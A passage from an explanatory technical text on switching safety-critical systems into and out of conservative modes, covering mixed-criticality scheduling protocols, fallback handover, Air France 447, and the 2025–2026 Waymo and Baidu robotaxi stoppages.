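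*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), a later paper by Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, moves part of the reasoning to before the emergency. A slow model identifies possible safe destinations and ways the robot might fail while operation is still normal. When a monitor raises an alarm, a faster planner finds a route to one of those destinations. This makes the slow model's delay matter less, but its preparations can be out of date. If it updates them every 10 seconds, a robot moving at 2 m/s may be up to 20 metres from where the model last assessed the scene.

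### Switching before the assumption fails

A system can also gain time by predicting a failure and switching before it happens. Massaro, Ursini and Martins (2018) tested this in *Integrating Proactive Mode Changes in Mixed Criticality Systems*, using simulated tasks with randomly generated processor faults. Their monitor recorded how much of its deadline each job had left when it finished. To predict failures, it used the smallest recent value and how fast that value was changing.

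One version applied rules to these measurements directly. Another also forecast the smallest value up to five steps ahead. If a missed deadline seemed imminent, the system was to stop releasing new low-criticality jobs and let the existing ones finish. Early warning gives the system time to switch modes without stopping jobs halfway and leaving data inconsistent.

The table gives the results under EDF and under fixed priorities.

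| When the system changes mode | EDF: missed deadlines | EDF: jobs completed | Fixed priorities: missed deadlines | Fixed priorities: jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7,030 | 104,050 | 9,758 | 104,050 |
| In reaction to a problem | 753 | 102,007 | 3,792 | 94,169 |
| By rules on recent measurements | 474 | 100,857 | 2,298 | 91,171 |
| By rules and a forecast | 227 | 92,064 | 1,914 | 91,081 |

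Forecasting reduced missed deadlines by 69.9 percent under EDF and 49.5 percent under fixed priorities, compared with reacting. But the system completed fewer jobs because it spent more time in conservative mode. Under EDF, it completed 9,943 fewer jobs and missed 526 fewer deadlines, a loss of about 19 completed jobs for each missed deadline avoided. Under fixed priorities, the loss was fewer than 2 jobs for each missed deadline avoided.

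Whether 19 jobs is too many to lose depends on how much harm a missed deadline would do. Losing 19 video frames would be worthwhile if a miss could cause a crash, but not if it would only affect another video frame. The results don't show how many of the switches were false alarms, but the lost jobs suggest that there were many under EDF.

False alarms become more common as the system looks further ahead. Under EDF, the typical forecast error was 9 percent of the deadline one step ahead and 25 percent five steps ahead. If the errors are normally distributed, catching about 98 percent of impending misses requires a margin of two typical errors. The system therefore has to switch whenever the forecast leaves less than 18 percent of the deadline one step ahead, or less than 50 percent five steps ahead. Many healthy jobs finish with less than half their deadline left, so the five-step threshold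 would cause false alarms.

The same happens on a street. Suppose a pedestrian can walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction and the pavement is 2 metres from the car's path. A car that brakes for anyone who could be in its path within 1 second will ignore the people on the pavement, because they can cover only 1.5 metres in that time. With a 3-second window, it will brake for everyone within 4.5 metres of its path and hardly move on a busy street.

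Prediction is therefore most useful when the early response causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. A forecast of trouble might justify easing off the accelerator, alerting the driver or postponing new low-priority work. The system can wait for stronger evidence before switching fully into conservative mode.

### What monitoring and switching cost

The calculations for a switch can be very fast. On the pendulum built by Nesti and colleagues, reading the sensors and the neural network's command, checking the state and choosing a controller took less than 10 microseconds. But the monitor ran only once every 2 milliseconds, so a fault could go unchecked for up to that long. On their rover, the laser scanner supplied new data every 100 milliseconds, during which the rover could travel 0.3 metres at full speed. Faster switching code would have made almost no difference in either case,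 but a faster scanner would have helped the rover.

Overheads matter more when many processor cores share the work. In *Mixed-criticality runtime mechanisms and evaluation on multicores*, Sigrist, Giannopoulou and colleagues (2015) implemented two mixed-criticality schedulers, one of them a version of EDF-VD, on a 4-core and a 60-core processor. They ran artificial task sets and an industrial avionics application. Including the measured overheads in the analysis reduced schedulability by as much as 97 percent, and the problems were worst on chips with many cores.

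This figure refers to schedulability, which is whether a set of tasks passes the test, and not to the share of the processor's time that monitoring used, although Burns and Davis describe it as the size of the overhead. A small overhead can have a large effect on schedulability. If 100 task sets each need 95 percent of the processor and overheads take another 6 percent, all 100 fail.

The share of processor time lost to overhead also depends on how often a task runs. An overhead of 0.1 milliseconds per job takes 0.1 percent of the processor for a task that runs ten times a second, but 10 percent for one that runs a thousand times a second. Burns and Davis also cite work suggesting that a processor should switch faster between tasks of the same criticality than between tasks of different criticality, which makes it harder to assign priorities.

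By contrast, *Implementation and evaluation of mixed criticality scheduling* reports suitably low overheads for two other scheduling methods on Linux, without changes to the core of the operating system. Because overheads vary, designers have to measure them on their intended hardware. Sigrist and colleagues recommend doing this early in the design and including the results in the scheduling analysis. They also call for processors and operating software whose overheads have verifiable upper bounds, since an average overhead can't support a guarantee about the worst case.

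## What goes wrong when the change is abrupt or happens everywhere at once

A fast switch to a verified fallback can still do harm. It may shut down far more than the fault requires, or start the fallback with outdated information. A person who takes over may not know what the system has stopped doing. If one cause triggers the switch in hundreds of machines at once, they may overload a fallback they all share.

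### One overrun that stops every minor task

In the classical protocol, a single job that exceeds its C(LO) puts the whole processor into conservative mode. Suppose a computer runs ten critical tasks and five low-criticality ones, all with a period and deadline of 100 milliseconds. Each critical task normally needs 4 milliseconds but may need 8, and each low-criticality task needs 10. Normal work takes 90 milliseconds out of every 100. One overrun adds at most 4 milliseconds, which fits in the spare 10, yet the classical rule stops all five low-criticality tasks.

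The computer could instead give each critical task its own mode, so that an overrun raises only that task's time allowance. If it runs the critical jobs first, it can calculate how much time is left for low-criticality jobs before starting any of them.

| Critical tasks that overrun | Low-criticality tasks that still fit | Low-criticality tasks the classical rule keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
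| 1 or 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 or 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 to 10 | 2 | 0 |

If each critical job has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of overrunning, at least one overruns in about 1 percent of periods, so the classical rule stops all five minor tasks about every ten seconds. Three or more overrun in the same period only once in 8.4 million periods, or about every ten days, and even then the computer usually has to skip just one job.

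Switching each task separately makes verification harder. Ten tasks with two modes each have 1,024 possible combinations. In this example, only the number of overruns matters, because the critical tasks are identical and share a deadline. When their deadlines differ, each combination may need its own check, and so may the transitions between combinations.

Engineers can limit the effects of an overrun by grouping tasks into components with reserved shares of the processor. Suppose component A gets 50 milliseconds of every 100 for five critical tasks and three minor ones, and component B gets the other 50 for five critical tasks and two minor ones. An overrun in A can't disturb B. But A has no spare time, so its first overrun forces it to drop a minor job even while B has 10 milliseconds idle. As a compromise, engineers can let A borrow B's idle time, which keeps the isolation as long as B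 can take the time back when it needs it.

Intermediate levels make the change less abrupt in a similar way. The delivery robot switches to conservative mode after four low-contrast images in a row, but it could start slowing to 1 metre per second after two. If the second image was a false alarm, the robot loses very little time. If the fog is real, the robot is already braking when it switches to conservative mode.

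Restricting only the part that failed is riskier for an AI agent than for separate tasks, where an overrun in one is much weaker evidence about the others. Suppose the server agent's changes to database settings keep failing their health checks, and the company suspends only those changes. The same model also proposes the security patches, so a fault in its judgement may affect those next. A reasonable rule might suspend one function when its own changes fail, and put the whole agent into conservative mode when failures appear in two unrelated functions.

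### What the fallback knows when it takes over

A fallback needs information about the situation it is taking over, such as the car's position, speed and surrounding obstacles. The quality of that information depends on what the fallback was doing before the switch. Engineers distinguish three kinds of standby. The times here are illustrative and assume a car travelling at 15 m/s.

| Standby | What the fallback does before the switch | Time to take over | Distance travelled meanwhile |
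|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Nothing, because it is switched off | 20 s | 300 m |
| Warm | Runs, and receives a copy of the main system's data once a second | 0.3 s | 4.5 m |
| Hot | Runs on live sensor data, with its output disconnected | 0.01 s | 0.15 m |

In the previous section's example, the car had 1.17 seconds for the whole switch, which rules out cold standby. A warm fallback is fast enough, but its copy of the data can be a second old, and the car travels 15 metres in that time. The fallback must therefore read the sensors again or correct the old positions for the car's movement. Hot standby avoids this, but the fallback then uses processor time constantly. Both controllers also receive the same input, so a corrupted sensor message could disable them together.

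Even a hot fallback can jolt the machine at the handover. Many simple controllers add two terms, one that depends on the current error and one that builds up over time to counter a steady load such as a hill. Suppose the delivery robot's fallback sets its motor drive, in percent, to

drive = 20 × error + stored correction

where the error is the target speed minus the actual speed, in metres per second, and a negative drive means braking. Each second, the stored correction changes by 10 times the error. The learned controller is climbing a hill at 2 metres per second with a drive of 40 percent when the fallback takes over with a target of 0.5. The error is −1.5.

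If the fallback starts with a stored correction of zero, it commands a drive of −30 percent, and the motors switch instantly from pulling to braking. If a hot fallback has run for a minute with its output disconnected, its correction has fallen by 15 every second to −900, so it brakes as hard as it can. Once the robot has stopped, the error is only +0.5, so the correction takes about three minutes to recover before the robot can move again.

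The usual remedy is bumpless transfer. At handover, the system sets the stored correction to 70, so the fallback's first command is −30 + 70 = 40 percent, the same as the learned controller's last one. The drive then falls smoothly. Bumpless transfer is a good choice when the last command was sound. But if the learned controller was accelerating towards a pedestrian, the fallback should brake at once, even if that causes a jolt.

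Remote advisers also work with old information. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, examines the staff who advise driverless cars in uncertain situations. Companies disclosed average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. With a delay of 300 milliseconds each way, a car moving at 15 m/s travels 9 metres between sending an image and receiving an answer, even if the adviser responds instantly.

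Every company told the senator's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, illegally passed a school bus after a remote adviser gave it incorrect information. It isn't clear whether delay contributed, but the car's own check didn't catch the error.

Holding the last command is also risky, because that command may have been meant only for a moment. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) reports that the automatic systems had briefly reduced thrust to slow the aircraft slightly, shortly before they disconnected. The disconnection then locked the engines at that temporary setting for 13 seconds, with the fans at 84 percent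 when level flight needed 95. The low thrust added to the aircraft's loss of speed, but the crew's steep climb was the main cause.

### Air France 447 and the pilots' picture of the aircraft

Under "normal law", the A330's usual control mode, the computers prevent the aircraft from stalling even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at so steep an angle that they lose lift. Under "alternate law", the computers no longer prevent a stall and only sound a warning.

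A loss of reliable airspeed data triggered the change. Three sets of probes measure airspeed, and the computers normally use the middle value. If one reading differs too much from the others, the computers reject it and average the other two. If those two also disagree, or if the chosen value drops by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to alternate law. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes, so the computers correctly treated their readings as unreliable. Lacagnina writes in *Sustained Stall* that the system was "reacting as designed".

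The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were flying the aircraft at 35,000 feet.

| Seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnect, and the pilot at the controls raises the nose |
| 11 | The other co-pilot calls out the loss of the speeds and mentions alternate law |
| 31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again, with the aircraft near 37,000 feet and climbing |
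| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the pilot applies full thrust but keeps raising the nose |
| About 100 | The captain has returned, and the warning stops as the aircraft falls at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 130 | The pilot lowers the nose, and the warning starts again |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea |

In pitch, alternate law holds an almost steady path without pilot input, so the change of law did not by itself make the aircraft hard to keep level. Blockages of this kind also usually clear within a minute or two. Roll did need active steering, because the stick now moved the control surfaces directly. The pilot made large movements in both pitch and roll at once. One possible reason, according to BEA, is that it was hard to take in that the two axes now behaved differently.

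The cockpit displays made it hard for the crew to tell which protections were left. Every version of alternate law produced the same message, that protections were lost, although protection against excessive loads on the airframe remained and some versions keep others. Only a small red flag beside the speed scale indicated that the aircraft was in the version without speed protections. The guidance bars on the main display vanished, then came back by themselves in a different mode and seem to have indicated that the nose should be raised.

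The stall warning was also misleading. It shut off when all the measured speeds were below 60 knots, because the angle-of-attack sensors are unreliable in such slow airflow. As a result, it went silent in the deepest part of the stall. When the pilot finally lowered the nose, which was the right response, the measured speeds rose and the warning came back.

It is uncertain how far ignorance of the mode caused the crash. One co-pilot named the mode, alternate law, after 11 seconds, so the information had reached the cockpit. BEA thinks the pilot at the controls may not have grasped what it implied, and may have kept to a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. BEA also gives weight to surprise, poor coordination between the pilots, fear of flying too fast, and training. The co-pilots had practised stalls in simulators at low altitude, where they expected the stall warning. At cruising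 altitude, the wings' angle to the airflow was only about 1.5 degrees below the threshold for triggering it.

Flying, an aviation magazine, lists remedies for both the people and the machine: better initial and recurrent training, clearer instrument displays, and a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds. Any system that hands control to a person needs similar remedies. An operator who takes over the delivery robot learns almost nothing from the message "reduced mode". A better one would be "Camera detection off. Robot stops only for objects within 1 metre. Top speed 0.5 metres per second." The operator needs to know what the fallback will and won't do before learning why the system switched.

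### The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases they also ask a remote adviser to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for an answer.

Most crossings went well. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company's filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026), describes how the arrangement broke down:

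- *From 12:00.* Some signals were dark, but the cars had no notable difficulty.
- *About 17:00.* Requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and answers took longer. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited.
- *About 17:55.* Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park cars or recall them to depots.

829 cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 23:00. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company counts as needing outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Not all of the stops were at dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled cars, but that seems to be the number of stops.

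The harm was mostly to other people. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. Staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The surge of requests also slowed the hotline that emergency crews use to contact the company, delaying calls that might have cleared the road.

Each car's request for confirmation was reasonable by itself. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. The failure arose because many cars needed the same remote staff at once. Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called it an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software fault in the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote advisers on duty for 3,000 cars,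 or one for every 43. That is enough only if few cars need help at the same time.

More advisers would not have helped if the cars had lost contact with them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also took down mobile phone networks, though Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections in its account. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* notes that some of the stopped cars were blocking each other, so an adviser who took requests in order might release a car that had nowhere to go.

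### How a shared fallback fills up

A fleet of 1,000 cars might have 40 advisers who each answer one request a minute, or 2,400 an hour in all. On an ordinary day each car needs help once every two hours, which keeps about eight advisers busy. In a power cut each moving car needs help every ten minutes, so demand starts at 6,000 requests an hour.

Simple subtraction suggests that the backlog grows by 3,600 requests an hour. After half an hour it would be 1,800, and a new request would wait 45 minutes. But 1,000 cars can't have 1,800 requests open, because a car that is waiting doesn't reach another junction. If W cars are waiting, their number changes at an hourly rate of

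6 × (1,000 − W) − 2,400 = 3,600 − 6W

Starting from an empty queue, this gives W = 600 × (1 − e^(−6t)) after t hours.

| Time since the power cut | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 236 | 6 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 379 | 9 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 570 | 14 minutes |
| Long run | 600 | 15 minutes |

The wait levels off at 15 minutes only because 600 cars are standing still, many of them at junctions, and the other 400 generate exactly as many requests as the advisers can answer. If the company had parked 600 cars safely at the start, 400 would still be moving and the junctions would be clear. In practice it would have to park a few more, since requests arrive in bunches. It would also have to act quickly, because the table shows that over a third of the final queue forms in the first five minutes.

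Doubling the number of advisers to 80 would still leave 200 cars waiting for two and a half minutes each. Reducing the number of requests works better. If a general notice about the power cut reduced each car's need for help to once every half hour, demand would be at most 2,000 requests an hour and no lasting queue would form.

Waymo has adopted this remedy. It can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert. The company also told city officials that it was creating a system to rank operational problems by urgency. In the imaginary fleet, if 50 of the 570 waiting cars were blocking junctions or emergency routes, the advisers could release them in just over a minute by answering them first.

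However, a wrong notice to the whole fleet affects every car in the region, while a wrong answer to one car's request affects one junction. Such a notice also returns decisions to the learned component. During the outage, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that asks for fewer confirmations has to rely more on its own reading of their gestures.

### The stoppages of 2026

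The closest parallel to San Francisco happened in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when dozens of driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the road. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the number at about 80 to 100 and describes several rear-end collisions and a passenger stranded on an elevated road for almost two hours. Police reported no injuries.

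The same article attributes the stoppage to lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which made each car carry out its minimal-risk stop. If so, the shared cause triggered the fallback everywhere at once, halting the cars in live traffic. The cause isn't settled, though. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) notes that police gave only a preliminary finding of "system failure" and that Baidu had not published its own explanation by September.

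The consequences went beyond the cars that stopped. Baidu suspended its whole Wuhan service and resumed it only in August, in some outlying districts. According to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026), China also suspended its authorisation of robotaxis for several months. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, would require a car to respond safely with its own on-board system when communications are unstable or remote help fails. Cars would then no longer depend on a shared fallback at the most dangerous moment.

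Not all of Waymo's further trouble in 2026 resembled the power cut. On 4 July, dozens of its cars stalled in gridlock after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them. The shared cause, gridlock, drained the cars' batteries, and the report mentions no backlog of requests.

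On 18 November, several Waymo robotaxis blocked traffic on flooded streets, and the company paused its San Francisco service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo said it had tracked the approaching storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. This early, partial change of mode probably limited the number of stranded cars but didn't prevent the stoppages.

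The regulatory action of November 2026 mainly concerned cars that stayed in normal mode when they should have detected that they were outside their envelope, rather than cars that overloaded a fallback. California banned Waymo's cars from freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways across the country. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) cites problems with closed lanes and construction zones, and a car that tried to pass a police vehicle that was deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) counts at least eight cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more after a software update meant to reduce them.

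*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars over the closed lanes and over a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. There were only eleven lane incidents, but cars that run the same software share its flaws, so isolating the cars involved would have left the same fault in the others.

### Whether violations are independent

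The fifth premise of the scheduling guarantee was that violations do not happen everywhere at once. In the imaginary fleet, about eight of the 1,000 cars need help at any moment on an ordinary day. If their needs were independent, the chance that more than 40 would need help at the same moment would be below 1 in 10¹⁵, and 40 advisers would seem far more than enough. But with one citywide power cut a year, more than 40 cars would need help at once every year. The risk of overload therefore depends mainly on how often a shared cause occurs, which can't be estimated from ordinary days' data.

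The premise also failed on Air France 447. Using the middle of three airspeed readings protects an aircraft against one bad probe, but all three probes were flying through the same ice. The premise can also fail inside a single computer. In the earlier example, three or more of the ten critical tasks overran together about every ten days. If a crowded street made all ten overrun in 1 period out of 1,000, the computer would have to drop three of its five minor tasks about every 100 seconds.

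Engineers who use scheduling theory protect critical tasks by verifying the case in which all of them overrun at once. A fleet operator who did the same would need 100 advisers to handle 6,000 requests an hour, about twelve times as many as are busy on an ordinary day. Few companies would pay for that. It is cheaper to give each car a fallback that is safe without outside help, such as pulling out of traffic, and to use the advisers to restore service. In a city, however, there may not be enough safe places for several hundred cars to pull over at once.

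Deliberate interference is another shared cause. Anyone who can produce a trigger can force a system into its conservative mode, and can choose a moment when the fallback is already busy. Designers can limit how far one trigger spreads and how much of a shared fallback any one source can occupy. Making the trigger harder to set off is a poor defence because it also delays the response to genuine failures. Designers should also assume that an attacker may hold the system in conservative mode for hours. If that mode is tolerable for only a few minutes, the attacker can easily shut the service down.

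## Returning to normal mode and avoiding needless switches

In the original mixed-criticality model, conservative mode was what Burns describes as a "sink" mode, one that the system never leaves. The only way back was to restart the machine, which the model did not cover. Researchers didn't expect a real system to enter the mode. Burns and Davis note that most later papers also let the system move to a higher criticality mode but never back to a lower one.

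Staying in conservative mode permanently would be impractical. Suppose a processor runs 100 critical jobs a second and 1 in 10,000 overruns its C(LO). The first overrun comes after 100 seconds on average, and the low-criticality tasks then stop until someone restarts the machine. Bate, Burns and Davis call this unacceptable in *A Bailout Protocol for Mixed Criticality Systems*. Failing to return can itself be a fault. Burns mentions an air traffic control system that failed because it didn't switch back from night mode to day mode.

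People are also likely to disable a safeguard if its false alarms take a lot of work to recover from. If a company has 30 delivery robots, each with three false alarms a day, and a technician needs 20 minutes to restart a robot, restarts take 30 hours of work a day. The company would probably raise the alarm threshold until the alarms stopped, or turn the monitor off, leaving the robots with no protection in real fog. Uber's one-second braking delay was also a response to false alarms.

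### Waiting for a quiet moment

The simplest time to return to normal mode is an idle instant, when the processor has finished every job released before that moment. No work left over from the overrun can then delay later jobs. Law, Bate and Lesage (2019) used this rule in *Industrial Application of a Partitioning Scheduler to Support Mixed Criticality Systems*, a study of Rolls-Royce aircraft engine control software, because it was the simplest fixed-priority scheme that allowed a return.

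A heavily loaded processor may take a long time to become idle, and a machine with several processors may never have all of them idle at once. Burns and Davis describe a protocol for such machines by Santy and colleagues. The system waits until the highest-priority critical task has no unfinished job, then waits for the next task, and so on down to the lowest. It then reintroduces all the low-criticality work. If another job overruns in the meantime, the process starts again.

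The system returns to normal mode once each critical task has gone quiet in turn, even if they are not all quiet at the same moment. If three critical tasks go quiet in turn at 12, 15 and 21 milliseconds, the system returns at 21, even if the first task released a new job at 20.

### The bailout protocol

Bate, Burns and Davis designed the bailout protocol to return to normal mode sooner by treating an overrun as a loan. When a critical job reaches its C(LO) without finishing, the protocol lends it C(HI) − C(LO), the most extra time it could need. The system then starts no newly released low-criticality jobs but lets earlier ones finish.

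When another job finishes early, the system reduces the debt by the time that job didn't use. When the system drops a low-criticality job, it reduces the debt by that job's whole C(LO). Once the debt reaches zero, the system notes the lowest-priority critical job that is still unfinished, and returns to normal mode when that job finishes. The system clears any remaining debt at an idle instant.

*An Enhanced Bailout Protocol for Mixed Criticality Embedded Software* (Bate, Burns and Davis, 2017) gives an example with five tasks, listed here from highest to lowest priority.

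| Task | Criticality | C(LO) | C(HI) | Period | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Low | 8 | | 24 | 12 |
| L2 | Low | 4 | | 26 | 12 |
| H1 | High | 4 | 10 | 48 | 24 |
| H2 | High | 8 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| L3 | Low | 12 | | 92 | 92 |

All five release a job at time 0, and H1 needs its full 10 units.

| Time | Event | Debt afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | L1 and L2 run | 0 |
| 12–16 | H1 runs for 4 units without finishing, and the system switches | 6 |
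| 16–22 | H1 runs for another 6 units and finishes | 6 |
| 22–24 | H2 runs for 2 units | 6 |
| 24 | The system drops L1's second job, which would have taken 8 units | 0 |
| 26 | The system drops L2's second job, because H2 is still unfinished | 0 |
| 30 | H2 finishes, and the system returns to normal mode | 0 |

The system spends 14 units in conservative mode and drops two jobs. If it had waited for an idle instant, it would have returned to normal mode at time 54, after 38 units and four dropped jobs.

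The system must wait from 24 to 30 even though the debt is already zero. If it returned to normal mode at 24, L2's second job would run from 26 to 30, and H2 would finish at 34, two units late.

The debt works as a safety measure because it limits how far the backlog can exceed what it would be if every job had taken exactly its C(LO). When the debt reaches zero, the backlog is no larger than normal mode can handle. Bate and colleagues prove that any system passing the AMC-rtb test still meets every critical deadline under the bailout protocol.

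They also give a formula for the longest time a return can take under either protocol, which comes to 68 units for these five tasks. But they consider such a guarantee of little use, because another overrun could send the system straight back to conservative mode.

### How much time the protocols save

Bate, Burns and Davis (2022) compared the bailout protocol with a newer one, AMC-RH, in *Analysis-Runtime Co-design for Adaptive Mixed Criticality Scheduling*. They simulated 500 random sets of 20 tasks for each kind of period, with 1 in 10,000 critical jobs overrunning. The table gives averages as percentages of the result when waiting for an idle instant. The first two columns of figures are for periods that are multiples of 20 or 25 milliseconds, as is typical in cars and aircraft.

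| | Bailout, typical periods | AMC-RH, typical periods | Bailout, random periods | AMC-RH, random periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of switches | 100 | 16.8 | 100 | 19.9 |
| Time in conservative mode | 36.9 | 1.7 | 78.4 | 4.1 |
| Low-criticality jobs dropped or late | 34.8 | 2.5 | 83.4 | 8.7 |

The bailout protocol doesn't reduce the number of switches, because it acts only after a switch. It also saves little time when periods are random, because the work is spread more evenly and an idle instant soon occurs.

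AMC-RH does better because it switches when a critical job is still unfinished after its normal-mode response time, R(LO), rather than when the job has run for too long. This time is measured from when the processor begins an unbroken stretch of work at that job's priority or higher. The AMC-rtb check already allows for low-criticality work until R(LO) has passed, so waiting doesn't endanger any critical deadline in a system that passes the check.

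In the five-task example, R(LO) for H1 is 16. If L1 had finished 2 units early, H1 would have used up its C(LO) at time 14, and the older protocols would have switched then. AMC-RH would have waited until time 16 and would not have switched if H1 had finished by then. However, some systems that AMC-rtb rejects would meet their deadlines under the older protocol but not under AMC-RH.

These reductions are large in relative terms, but few jobs were lost to begin with. In the earlier bailout experiments, with the processor 90 percent loaded, the system lost 0.039 percent of low-criticality jobs when it waited for an idle instant and 0.024 percent under the bailout protocol. The choice of protocol matters more when overruns are common.

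Law, Bate and Lesage (2020), in *Justifying the Service Provided to Low Criticality Tasks*, studied the losses in engine control software from a real aircraft. One of its tasks saves engine data to flash memory every 12.5 milliseconds. They reclassified this task as low-criticality, which let them allow it 60 times as large a share of the processor. The task can skip up to four jobs in a row without losing data, but must then complete at least four before it skips again.

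The study simulated 1,000 half-hour runs, using running times measured on the software. Skips were about 350 milliseconds apart on average, which is surprisingly frequent given the assumption that overruns are very rare. The task met its requirement 99.995 percent of the time, but with a skip every 350 milliseconds, the other 0.005 percent means a failure about every two hours. The study measured the gaps between skips, not the share of time spent in conservative mode, so its results can't be compared directly with those in the table.

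### Switching less often

Engineers can often raise C(LO) without any loss. Suppose a low-criticality task needs 2 units in every 10. A critical task with lower priority usually needs 3 units in every 12 but may need 9. With C(LO) at 3, the transition check gives a response time of 9 + 2 = 11, within the deadline of 12. With C(LO) at 8, the critical job still finishes by time 10 in normal mode, so only one low-criticality job can delay it and the check still gives 11. Above 8, a second low-criticality job could delay it and the check fails. Setting C(LO) to 8 therefore lets the critical job take more than twice its usual time without causing a switch.

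For larger systems, a program searches for the largest factor by which it can multiply every critical task's C(LO), then tries to raise each C(LO) further. In the experiments at 90 percent load, this form of sensitivity analysis reduced dropped jobs from 0.039 to 0.027 percent by itself, and to 0.014 percent with the bailout protocol.

The system can also reuse spare time as it runs. If a job with a budget of 10 units finishes after 7, the system can add the other 3 to the next job's budget.

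Another approach is to tolerate a set number of overruns, F, before dropping anything. In the example from *Robust Mixed-Criticality Systems* by Burns and colleagues, F was 3. The count resets to zero at each idle instant.

Even a small F can make the system drop work far less often. Suppose 50 critical jobs run between idle instants, which come ten times a second, and each job has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of overrunning. A system that reacts to the first overrun switches about every two seconds. If F is 3, it drops work only about once every five days. The engineers have to reserve time for the three overruns in advance, and the benefit is much smaller if overruns have a common cause.

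Feedback can correct small overruns without a mode change. Burns and Davis cite work by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which the system makes small adjustments to later time budgets until it is back to normal. For example, if an obstacle check runs 4 milliseconds over, the computer could take 1 millisecond from the time budgeted for each of the next four video images. The corrections have to be small, or the budgets will swing back and forth.

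### What changes with a learned component

All these methods work best when overruns are brief and rare. In the 2017 simulations, the number of dropped jobs grew in proportion to the overrun rate until about 1 critical job in 100 overran. When every critical job overran, the system dropped almost all low-criticality jobs under every protocol with a conservative mode. Fog affects a camera network similarly because it persists from one image to the next.

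Learned components have a rough equivalent of the idle instant. A delivery robot could wait to switch back until it is standing still with nothing nearby, and an AI agent could wait until it has no open transactions. Waiting makes the handover clean, but it doesn't show that the fog has lifted or that the agent's judgement has improved. The loan idea transfers less well, because correct detections can't make up for a missed pedestrian.

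### Oscillation between modes

A system that leaves and re-enters normal mode at the same threshold may switch back and forth rapidly. Jäger and colleagues describe this problem in safety filters, which correct a controller's commands near a safety boundary. Small fluctuations turn the correction on and off, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors.

Two ways to avoid needless switches are to set separate thresholds for leaving normal mode and returning to it, and to require a minimum stay in conservative mode. Suppose the delivery robot's monitor averages image contrast over each second, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows which mode the robot is in under three rules, all of which switch it to conservative mode when contrast falls below 40.

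| Second | Contrast | Return at 40 | Return at 50 | Return at 50 after at least 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 2 | 39 | Conservative | Conservative | Conservative |
| 3 | 41 | Normal | Conservative | Conservative |
| 4 | 38 | Conservative | Conservative | Conservative |
| 5 | 42 | Normal | Conservative | Conservative |
| 6 | 39 | Conservative | Conservative | Conservative |
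| 7 | 51 | Normal | Normal | Conservative |
| 8 | 44 | Normal | Normal | Conservative |
| 9 | 38 | Conservative | Conservative | Conservative |
| 10 | 46 | Normal | Conservative | Conservative |
| 11 | 52 | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 12 | 54 | Normal | Normal | Normal |

With a single threshold, the robot changes mode eight times in 12 seconds. Separate thresholds reduce this to four, and the minimum stay reduces it to two because the robot ignores the brief clear patch at second 7. However, the robot then spends 9 seconds in conservative mode instead of 4. The single-threshold robot would hardly benefit from its extra time in normal mode, though, because it needs 0.75 seconds to brake from 2 to 0.5 metres per second and would spend much of the time speeding up and slowing down.

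The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the ordinary fluctuation in the readings. The minimum stay should apply only to conservative mode, since a minimum stay in normal mode would prevent the robot from switching back when a new alarm occurs. If the robot keeps returning to normal mode and failing, the designers could have it double the minimum stay each time and call a person after the third failure.

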